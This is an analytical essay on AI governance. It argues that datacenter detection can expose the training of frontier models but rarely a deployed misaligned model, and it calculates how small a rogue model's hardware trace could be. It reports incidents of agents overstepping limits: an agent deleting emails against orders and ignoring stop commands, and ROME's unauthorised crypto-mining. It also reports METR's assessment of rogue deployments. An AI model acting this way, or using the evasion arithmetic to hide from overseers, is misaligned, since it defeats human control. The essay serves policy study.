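# Why datacenter detection can reveal the training of new AI models but rarely a misaligned model already in use

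## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Facility detection means finding and watching datacenters from outside, using satellite images, heat, power supply, building permits and other public records. It is useful for AI policy because developers train the most capable AI models at very large computing sites, which are hard to hide. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that six included satellite surveillance.

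A monitoring scheme that relies on detecting facilities can still miss a second danger, that of an already trained model pursuing aims nobody intended. Such a model can run on ordinary commercial computers, so it doesn't require a new building.

Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a state signs an agreement that limits AI development, then secretly builds a datacenter to train a model that exceeds the limit. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls undeclared facilities like this one "dark compute" and treats finding them as a critical problem for any such agreement. In the second, a finished model with aims of its own uses a false name to rent servers from a compute provider, a company that rents out computing power.

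A satellite analyst has a fair chance of finding the secret site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists ordinary satellite images as a way to spot datacenters and their power infrastructure under construction, and thermal images as a way to spot datacenters in use. Thermal images work because chips that run and need cooling around the clock keep a building's temperature within a narrow range. The analyst probably could not tell from the images that the chips inside were AI chips, and might mistake the site for another kind of industrial building, but would still have grounds for asking to inspect it.

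An analyst has almost no evidence of a model running on rented servers. The building that houses them existed before the model began using the servers, and the analyst may have known about it for years. A change in one tenant among many isn't visible from above. Any trace is in the provider's own records of accounts, payments, the number of chips in use and the hours they ran.

### Training, weights and inference

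Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large webs of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's **weights**. **Training** is the computation that produces or changes the weights. Software feeds billions or trillions of examples through the network, measures how far off the outputs are, and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little. **Inference** is running the finished model to produce outputs, as when someone asks it to plan a trip and it writes an itinerary. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights.

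Training produces a set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without the training data, the training site or the developer's consent. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, argues that governments can keep chips from someone because chips are physical objects, but that restricting access to data, algorithms or models is much harder.

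An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone may download. Once people have copies, the developer cannot turn them all off. Some developers instead keep the weights on computers they control and let customers send questions to the model over the internet. A **deployed model** is any model already trained and in use, whether by the public, by customers or inside the company that made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders know especially little about the systems AI companies use only internally, so a model can be in heavy use before anyone outside has heard of it.

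Training and running a model differ most in how long they last and how many chips must work together. Pre-training, the first stage and the one that uses the most computing, takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Those chips must constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to put them close together on very fast connections. Pre-training is therefore a long job in one place, or in a few places with a great deal of power. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of that computing, and copies of a model answering different people can run in different buildings or countries.

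Running models in general is not a small business, though. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a report from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, states that most AI computing power goes to operating models rather than training them, and that a model in high demand needs thousands of chips in specialised datacenters. It would be wrong to conclude that inference is always light and training always heavy. A popular service is a large physical thing. A single copy, or a few dozen copies, is a much smaller one, and the smaller one is what matters for a model hiding on rented servers. (How many chips a copy needs is a matter of arithmetic, which comes later.)

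Developers usually adjust a model after pre-training. This later work also counts as training, since it changes the weights, but it needs far less computing. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger ones. Somebody could therefore turn a harmless open-weight model into a harmful one without a site that satellite images would reveal. People who say that training is visible from space mean the pre-training of a leading model.

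Meanwhile, inference is using more computing. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that developers now get extra ability out of finished models by letting them reason for longer or try a problem many times, which sometimes takes nearly as much computing as a small training run. A model that needed this much computing to be dangerous would need more chips and would leave a larger trace, but the chips would not all have to be in one new building.

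### Misaligned models and rogue AI

A **misaligned model** is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The term describes how the model behaves, not where it runs or who can stop it. A company may have a misaligned model in its own product for a long time and either not know or not be very concerned.

**Rogue AI** is a narrower term, meaning a misaligned model acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. The press uses it more loosely. Fortune (2026) applied it to an incident involving Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents (models set up to carry out tasks on a computer) behave. Her own agent deleted her emails in bulk, although she had told it not to act without her approval, and it carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop. The agent was misaligned, but it never really escaped her control, because she had set it up herself, could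 see what it was doing, and stopped it by what Fortune likened to pulling the plug. It therefore doesn't meet the stricter definition.

The experimental agent ROME is harder to classify. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes how ROME mined cryptocurrency on graphics chips that its researchers had set aside for its training. Nobody had authorised the mining, but the model was running where the researchers had put it, on chips they had authorised. The mining was discovered after the firewall of Alibaba Cloud, the compute provider, flagged a burst of security violations from the researchers' servers.

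Both incidents can be compared with what METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start one. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness to grow substantially within months. A rogue deployment inside an AI company would be unknown and unlawful activity on the company's own chips, at lawful sites that the company openly owns or rents.

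A model may misbehave where its operators deployed it, or it may run somewhere nobody authorised. In the first case, someone already knows the model exists, has a right to read its logs and can shut it down, but may not be watching. In the second, someone must first discover that the model is running. Official documents have not settled on this distinction or any other. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls for governments to agree on a shared definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control scenario" only for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That bar is higher than METR's, since a company might quickly find and delete a rogue deployment.

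### The argument in five steps

The case that facility detection covers one danger and largely misses the other runs as follows.

1. Facility detection finds large or new computing sites.
2. Training a leading model needs such a site.
3. Running a finished model does not.
4. So facility detection reveals little about a deployed model.
5. So a promise of safety without mass surveillance is incomplete if it rests on facility detection.

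Mass surveillance here means collecting information on most people or their computers without suspecting anyone in particular. A rule that every computer must report what it is running would count as mass surveillance, but a warrant to search one customer's rented servers would not.

AI policy has assumed steps 1 and 2 for some years. Heim and colleagues argue that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which nobody can acquire or use inconspicuously. Ansari found the same focus on training in the European Union's AI Act, a United States executive order that is no longer in force and Britain's emerging code of practice, all of which set their thresholds by the computing power used in training and attach no duty to inference.

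Step 4 follows only if facility detection finds large or new sites and not much else, which is slightly more than step 1 states. Step 4 does not depend on step 2, which explains why facility detection is worth having. If step 2 were false, a scheme built on facility detection would no longer reveal training, and it would be no better at finding a running model.

Researchers can test step 1 by giving an analyst or a program images of buildings whose purpose is already known, then counting the datacenters missed at each size. On this kind of evidence, Koopmanschap and Barten put reliable satellite detection at sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used for AI. Below that size detection falls off sharply, and 100 such chips fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive outward sign. This supports the "not much else" that the argument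 requires. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single public analysis and assumes nobody is hiding the site. Trials against deliberate concealment would provide stronger evidence, but the people best placed to run them work for intelligence agencies and seldom publish.

The evidence for step 2 includes records of how many chips real training runs used, for how long, and in how many places, as well as experiments in spreading training across many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, says that datacenters of the size used for leading models cannot be hidden, but finds that spreading training in this way would weaken the assumption that a developer needs such a datacenter.

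Step 3 rests mostly on calculation. Dividing the size of the model's weights by the memory of a chip gives the number of chips needed for one copy, and multiplying that by the number of copies gives the total. This result can be checked against the equipment people use every day to run open-weight models, which is publicly known. The step is reliable for a handful of copies but gets weaker as the number grows, so anyone who relies on it should state how many copies they are assuming.

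Step 4 follows if the earlier steps hold, but we can also check it independently by asking, for each case of a misaligned model in use, who noticed it and from what trace. A single case in which a satellite image or a power record exposed a running model would count against the step. The ROME incident supports it, since the alarm came from a provider's network security. Datacenter detection may still restrict a running model indirectly, because a government that has located the chips at a site can inspect them or order them switched off.

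Step 5 is a judgement about what the proposals promise, and it rests on two kinds of evidence. The first is the text of the proposals, which shows what each promises to prevent and how. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a plan that registers chips and datacenters but does not try to track down existing open-weight models. The second is how much privacy would be lost under whatever measures filled the gap. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expects that tracking inference would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs, because it requires learning something about what customers use the computing power for. Ansari agrees that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. However, Heim and colleagues observe that datacenter operators already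 know a few useful facts about each customer without reading any content, such as the type and number of chips and the volume of internet traffic.

Step 5 claims only that the promise is incomplete, which is a weaker charge than calling it false. If such limited facts are enough to find a misaligned model on rented servers, someone could complete the promise without watching everyone. Otherwise, the promise would have to drop either safety or privacy, or rely on a defence that works without locating the model.

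## What satellite images and site records can show about a training project

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the reasoning that later proposals for detecting AI training draw on. They argued that computing power is the ingredient of AI a government could most easily observe and control, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips in a datacenter that uses a lot of electricity. There were also few sites to watch. A Microsoft datacenter in Iowa, of the type OpenAI used to train GPT-4, probably had a capacity of more than 100 megawatts (MW), and only around 140 datacenters were that large in 2023.

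The case for detection was mainly about training from the start. Sastry and colleagues rated the detectability of computing power "high" and that of a finished model "low". They thought it would be extremely difficult to find every copy of a model in use, and this was one reason they wanted governments to regulate development as well as deployment.

An analyst has to find a candidate site, confirm that it is a datacenter, estimate its power, infer how many chips it holds and work out who uses them. An error at one step carries over into the next.

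### Finding a candidate site

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes a database of large AI datacenters. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, then use satellite images to pinpoint the buildings. For example, after reading that Amazon had datacenters in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

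The most common error at this step is missing a site that nobody has written about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding datacenters from scratch. Even a "hyperscale" site (at least 50 to 100 MW) may look too generic to recognise without a tip. Automated search is still mostly an idea, partly because a program would have to distinguish datacenters from other industrial buildings.

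This is hard to reconcile with the 10 MW threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten give for reliable satellite detection. The most likely explanation is that the two describe different tasks. An analyst who knows which district to search may well recognise a 10 MW datacenter, but an analyst searching a whole country might overlook a much larger one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for unannounced sites through their suppliers. A datacenter needs many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private documents could point to a buyer who has declared no datacenter.

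Epoch AI has quickly expanded its database of data centers. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the database with 13 sites, all in the United States. In November 2025, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that the sites held an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing power. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's estimate had reached 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts (GW), nearly twice the peak demand of New York City.

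The database consists largely of sites that companies or journalists had already mentioned, so 46% is not the chance of finding a secret site. The missing 54% is not necessarily hidden either, since Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that many datacenters below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power.

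Chip sales give a rough idea of how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known corporate owner. About 1.1 million more are in China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. From this, they conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even the low end of that range would fill several sites of 100,000 chips each.

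### Confirming that it is a datacenter

From above, a datacenter is a very large building with a flat, often white roof, and so is a warehouse. Epoch AI relies on a combination of three features to tell them apart:

- cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on the roof or around the building;
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along its sides;
- a substation, where electricity from the grid is brought down to a usable voltage.

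The Federation of American Scientists adds that a building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. An analyst needs images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less to see these details.

Most mistakes at this step happen because datacenters vary in design, and analysts can overlook one that lacks the usual visible features. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors. Amazon's standard datacenter has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Analysts can also mistake another large building for a datacenter when the substation next to it serves a different customer.

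Even a confirmed datacenter may hold no AI chips. When Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in November 2024, more than 80% of datacenter electricity went to work other than AI, and they doubted that satellite images could show which datacenters were used for AI.

Newer evidence suggests that cooling sometimes distinguishes AI datacenters from others, because AI chips packed closely together produce so much heat. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia where builders began clearing three zones in October 2023. Only two of them later had the amount of cooling typical of AI work. But Huawei wasn't disguising the campus, and Epoch AI could also use the company's own disclosures. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state determined to hide AI chips could hide the extra cooling fairly easily.

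### Estimating power and inferring the number of chips

"We focus on cooling because it's a very useful clue," Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity shows roughly how much power its equipment can draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans, then calculates:

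IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that goes to servers and network equipment. Estimating it from cooling capacity requires dividing that capacity by a factor, because the cooling also removes heat from things like lighting and power supplies. To estimate the whole facility's power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

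One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW based on these numbers. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Estimates are not always this accurate. Going by manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be as little as half or as much as double the estimate. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they fell between 77% and 118% of that figure, but it had adjusted its model using the same data, so the comparison makes the method look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

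Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft datacenter in Wisconsin, so their first estimate of its power was 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Permits for backup generators can help check estimates of a site's power. Diesel generators pollute the air, so local authorities usually require a permit that lists how many there are and how powerful each one is. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, though some of the largest AI datacenters now have much less backup power. Epoch AI collected six estimates of the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

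An analyst can then estimate the number of chips at a site by dividing its IT power by the power needed for each chip, including the chip's share of the server and the network. The processors in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW. Scher and Thiergart estimate about 130 MW for the same number of chips, based on the specification of a complete server. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* adds network switches for a total of about 150 MW, and gives 200 MW as a plausible upper figure because a leading cluster in the next few years may need denser hardware. At 150 MW, each H100 accounts for 1.5 kW, roughly twice what the chip itself uses.

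Because sites use different chips, Epoch AI converts its results into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's total computing speed. The usual error in this conversion is assuming the wrong chip. The chips aren't visible from above, so Epoch AI often infers their type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

Estimates of a datacenter's computing power depend heavily on which chips the analyst assumes it uses. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI datacenter, has 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, has 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An analyst who measured Horinger's electrical power perfectly but assumed it had the same chips as Colossus 2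 would overestimate its computing power by a factor of about two and a half.

### Asking who uses it

Permits and company statements often identify a site's owner. The user is harder to identify, because AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular building are often secret. Even when the owner develops AI itself, outsiders may be guessing who uses the site. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner of the chips and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user, but marks the user "speculative".

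A large AI site isn't necessarily training a leading model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to other things. Satellite images can, however, show whether a building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for the coloured streaks that turning fans leave in the images and for water vapour above the cooling towers. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane stood over it, so Epoch AI judged that it wasn't yet working at full capacity. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked in front. This is good evidence that the chips were in use, but it doesn't show what they were being used for.

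### Two sites compared with what was said about them

The Federation of American Scientists tried these methods on two sites, one under construction and one in operation.

The first is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the largest datacenter builder in the Middle East and North Africa, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each there. An image from May 3, 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. Nobody could have known from this image that a datacenter was coming. On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced the project and said that it had broken ground. A free, low-resolution image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil inside, which supports Khazna's statement.

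The next announcement was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and an image from August 22 shows the metal framework still only nearing completion. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase.

The opening date also moved. In October 2024 Khazna promised that the datacenter would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it said an initial phase would be completed in December 2026. The images fit the later date much better. Anyone relying on the first announcement would have expected working chips more than a year too early.

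The second site is Colossus in Memphis, an older neighbour of Colossus 2 that the AI company xAI built to hold 200,000 AI chips. The Federation identified three substations in an image from October 19, 2025. The local utility had already published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as big as the 150 MW substation, which suggested that it had the same capacity. A utility statement from May 2025 confirmed that xAI had requested another 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. Epoch AI estimated 200 to 500 MW from the cooling equipment. That range includes the utility's figure, but it would have been too wide to enforce a limit of, say, 300 MW.

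In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to generate electricity at Colossus. By April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 turbines there, which the Federation calls a clear violation. After public complaints xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. The satellite image from October shows 12 turbines.

A search of grid records alone could miss training projects. In spring 2025, a good part of the site's generating equipment, including the turbines, did not depend on the grid.

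### Sites built to be hidden

Unlike Khazna and xAI, a state breaking an agreement would try to conceal its datacenter. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines an extreme case of this, a datacenter with 100,000 H100s on the seabed.

Such a site would be very hard to see once it was running. Ordinary cameras cannot see down to the 30 to 35 meters at which current underwater datacenters operate. Heat is not much help either. The amount by which the site warms the water flowing past it is roughly:

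temperature rise = waste heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the site × depth of water that mixes)

If a site 100 meters wide releases 200 MW of waste heat into the sea and the heat mixes to a depth of 10 meters, a current of only 0.17 meters per second limits the warming to 0.3°C. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by that much, and coastal currents are usually faster. The heat could be detectable in a calm inlet or a lake.

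Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of a datacenter's electrical transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 kilometers, which would usually mean placing them in the other country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also hum at the same frequency.

Construction would be much easier to notice. The builder would need 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, and only about 14 to 17 countries have the heavy, submarine-building shipyards needed to make them. It would also need a power cable from the shore. Around 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay one this large. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can help identify one that has switched its transponder off. However, monitors would have to be watching at the time of construction, so they would miss a cable laid before an agreement began.

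Repairs could later expose an underwater site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A technician on land can replug a cable or clean a connector, but the operator of an underwater site would have to keep sending ships or install a great deal of spare equipment.

For these reasons, hidden sites on land are more likely, according to the paper. A state could put a datacenter with its own power supply in a mine and pass the construction off as mining or civil engineering. It could more easily use an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract no attention. A site on land may be easier to detect in operation than one on the seabed, but it is far easier to build unnoticed. This is a serious weakness in facility detection, because satellite images are most informative during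 construction.

A state could also divide the chips among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 datacenters with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use. That is below Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold for reliable detection. (A later section covers how well training works when spread over many sites.) Supplying the power would be feasible, because about 500 datacenters worldwide already exceeded 10 MW, and a naval reactor can supply tens of megawatts or more. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend monitoring datacenters but relying mainly on tracking the chips.

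Better chips will make a given amount of computing easier to hide because it will need less power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, work that needs 150 MW with H100s would need about 14 MW after five years and 9 MW after six. But the largest projects are using more power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A developer trying to train the world's most capable model will therefore probably remain visible for some time, but one trying only to match an older model will not.

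### What a positive finding establishes

Nobody has tried to hide the Horinger campus, and Epoch AI, as an outsider, was able to establish where it is, that Huawei owns the chips, roughly how much power and computing it has, and about when each building started running. This information is valuable to a government enforcing a limit on training. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, images will probably be especially useful when combined with inspections.

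Satellite images and site records do not identify a model. Cooling fans run whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a misaligned model needs no more cooling than an aligned one of the same size. To find out which model is running and how it behaves, an investigator would need the operator's own records, a cooperative employee or access to the machines. Workload classification, which infers the type of job from measurements such as power draw and network traffic, generally requires equipment inside the building and would not reveal the model's goals.

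## Calculating what a running model needs and what trace it leaves

A finished model needs enough memory to hold its weights and enough computing speed to produce answers at a useful rate. Developers of open-weight models publish the figures needed to estimate both, and therefore how large a trace a rogue model would leave.

### Memory and power for one copy

Consider a model with a trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. If its developer stores each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights take up:

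1 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes (GB)

An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, and datacenter operators commonly install these chips in servers of eight. One server therefore has 640 GB, enough for the whole model with 140 GB to spare.

In practice the fit is tighter. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a guide to running a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a minimum of 600 GB for the 4-bit version. That would leave only 40 GB free on a server with eight 80 GB H100s. The guide recommends eight H200 or H20 chips, which have more memory. Anyone who wanted the model to do much work would probably choose a larger server than the H100 one.

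At the earlier estimate of 1.5 kW per H100, including overheads, a server with eight H100s draws 12 kW, about as much as 11 American homes. A 150 MW training site with 100,000 H100s draws 12,500 times as much. The estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's figures for the Amazon datacenter that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has 1.1 GW of power and computing capacity equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s, or about 1.6 kW per H100 equivalent.

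Larger models need more memory, but newer chips also have more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, released in July 2026. Its weights take up 1,560 GB, so an operator using H100s would need three servers and about 36 kW. The chipmaker AMD (2026) fitted it onto a single server of eight newer chips, each with 288 GiB of memory (about 309 GB). AMD estimates that the weights and one conversation of a million tokens (words or parts of words) would take up 71% of the server's memory. AMD checked that the model worked by running it on all 1,319 problems in a school mathematics test. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size and also ran on one server of eight chips.

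Spheron says that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for Kimi K3. This is probably advice for serving many customers efficiently, since eight are enough to run the model. At 1.5 kW each, 64 chips would draw about 100 kW, or 1% of the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable. A model with ten trillion parameters would need at least 64 H100s. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep the sizes secret, so outsiders can't say exactly how many chips a stolen copy would need. But Sastry and colleagues note that people can often compress a large model, or distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it), so that it runs on a wider range of hardware.

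### Why one server can hold many conversations

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to move weights from memory to the circuits that do the calculations. When a server has only one user, moving the weights takes longer than the calculations. But the chips can use the same weights for other users' tokens once they are loaded, so operators process many conversations together.

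Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out how much this helps for Kimi K2.6, another trillion-parameter model, on a rack of 72 connected Nvidia chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. If there are B users, the time needed to serve them all, in milliseconds, is whichever of these is larger:

- moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B
- calculating: 1.5 × B

Moving 500 GB of weights 1,000 times, once for every token of the answer, takes nearly all of the 869 milliseconds. That time stays the same for any number of users. Serving 100 users takes 919 milliseconds and serving 869 takes 1,304, so almost nine times as many people get an answer in 42% more time. Above about 870 users, calculation becomes the bottleneck, and adding more people only makes everyone wait longer.

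The formula assumes that the chips run at their advertised speeds. When Epoch AI adjusted a fuller version to match 111 tests on real chips, the estimate for the rack fell from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

On a smaller server, memory limits the number of users more tightly. The chips store intermediate results for each conversation so that they don't have to process all the earlier text again for every new token. In Epoch AI's example, the results for an 8,000-token conversation take up about 280 MB, so the 40 GB left over on eight H100s would hold at most about 140 conversations of that length. In tests on eight H200s, vLLM had room for 715,072 tokens, or about 90 such conversations. With a setting that divides the stored results among the chips, it had room for eight times as many.

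The number of servers is a poor guide to the number of agents, because a rogue model on one server could work on dozens of tasks at once using a single copy of the weights.

### Operations in a year of running

Training thresholds in AI laws are measured in arithmetic operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the threshold as 10^25 for the European Union and 10^26 for the United States' AI Diffusion Framework. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so 10^26 is a reasonable figure for a very large run.

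The number of operations needed to run a model depends on its active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for a given token. Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and selects 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. All 2.8 trillion must stay in memory, however, because the next token may need different experts, so the memory needed depends on the total number of parameters.

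Each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. For a model with 50 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second all year:

2 × 50 billion = 10^11 operations per token

10^11 × 100 tokens per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^20 operations per year

A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 300,000 times as many operations as the running model. For a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters, the ratio falls to about 150,000.

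This calculation assumes a single stream of text. It leaves out the work of processing the text the model reads and of relating each new token to earlier ones, the latter of which grows with the length of the conversation. A busy server does much more computation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100 a top speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so eight of them could perform up to 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, or 1/200 of the training run's total.

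A thousand such servers could in theory perform 5 × 10^26 operations in a year, as many as training Grok 4 took. In practice they would perform far fewer, because chips running a model spend so much time moving data. Despite the factor of 300,000, a large rogue deployment could still use a lot of computing. It would be hard to detect mainly because its servers could be in different places.

Longer reasoning means each task takes more computation, but it doesn't require a bigger server. A model that writes ten times as many tokens before each action can run on the same chips and act a tenth as often. To act as often as before, it would need to run ten times as many streams of text in parallel, and eventually more servers.

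Long inputs have a similar effect. Epoch AI estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000, as in some long tasks for agents. A rogue agent with inputs that long might need 40 servers and 480 kW to generate as much as one server could with 8,000-token inputs.

### A thousand servers among the world's AI chips

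A thousand servers with eight H100s each would draw about 12 MW. If they were all in one new building, an analyst would have a reasonable chance of finding it, since about 830 servers are enough to reach 10 MW. But copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings. If the servers were spread evenly over 100 existing datacenters, they would add 120 kW to each, which is 1.2% of the power of a 10 MW datacenter or 0.12% of a 100 MW one.

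Many datacenters could host a running model. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the cloud regions (groups of connected datacenters near a particular city) of six large compute providers in October 2023. Of the 187 regions they found, 101, spread across 30 countries, rented out the Nvidia AI chips they were looking for. Some countries had chips more suited to running models than to training them, so those countries might get little attention under a monitoring scheme that covered only training sites.

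An even spread would have been difficult at the time, though. Only nine regions offered the H100, then the newest chip, and eight were in the United States. The providers keep the number of chips in each region confidential, but experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that some regions had very few. Ten extra servers might have stood out in those regions.

AI computing capacity has grown enormously since 2023 but is still concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

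Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with about 16 million probably in operation. The 8,000 H100s would be 0.05% of those in operation. They would use a larger share of the electricity, about 0.1%, because H100s are less efficient than newer chips. The 8,000 H100s would need 12 MW, while The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the power needed for the world's AI chips as more than 10 GW.

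The stock tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. That would bring it to about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and 8,000 would be just over 0.01% of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it ships 8,000 H100-equivalents about every nine hours.

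The rent for 8,000 chips would also be a small part of the market. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. This suggests a price of very roughly $15,000 per H100-equivalent per year, or about $30 million a quarter for 8,000. A smaller customer might well pay more. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than 300 times that $30 million.

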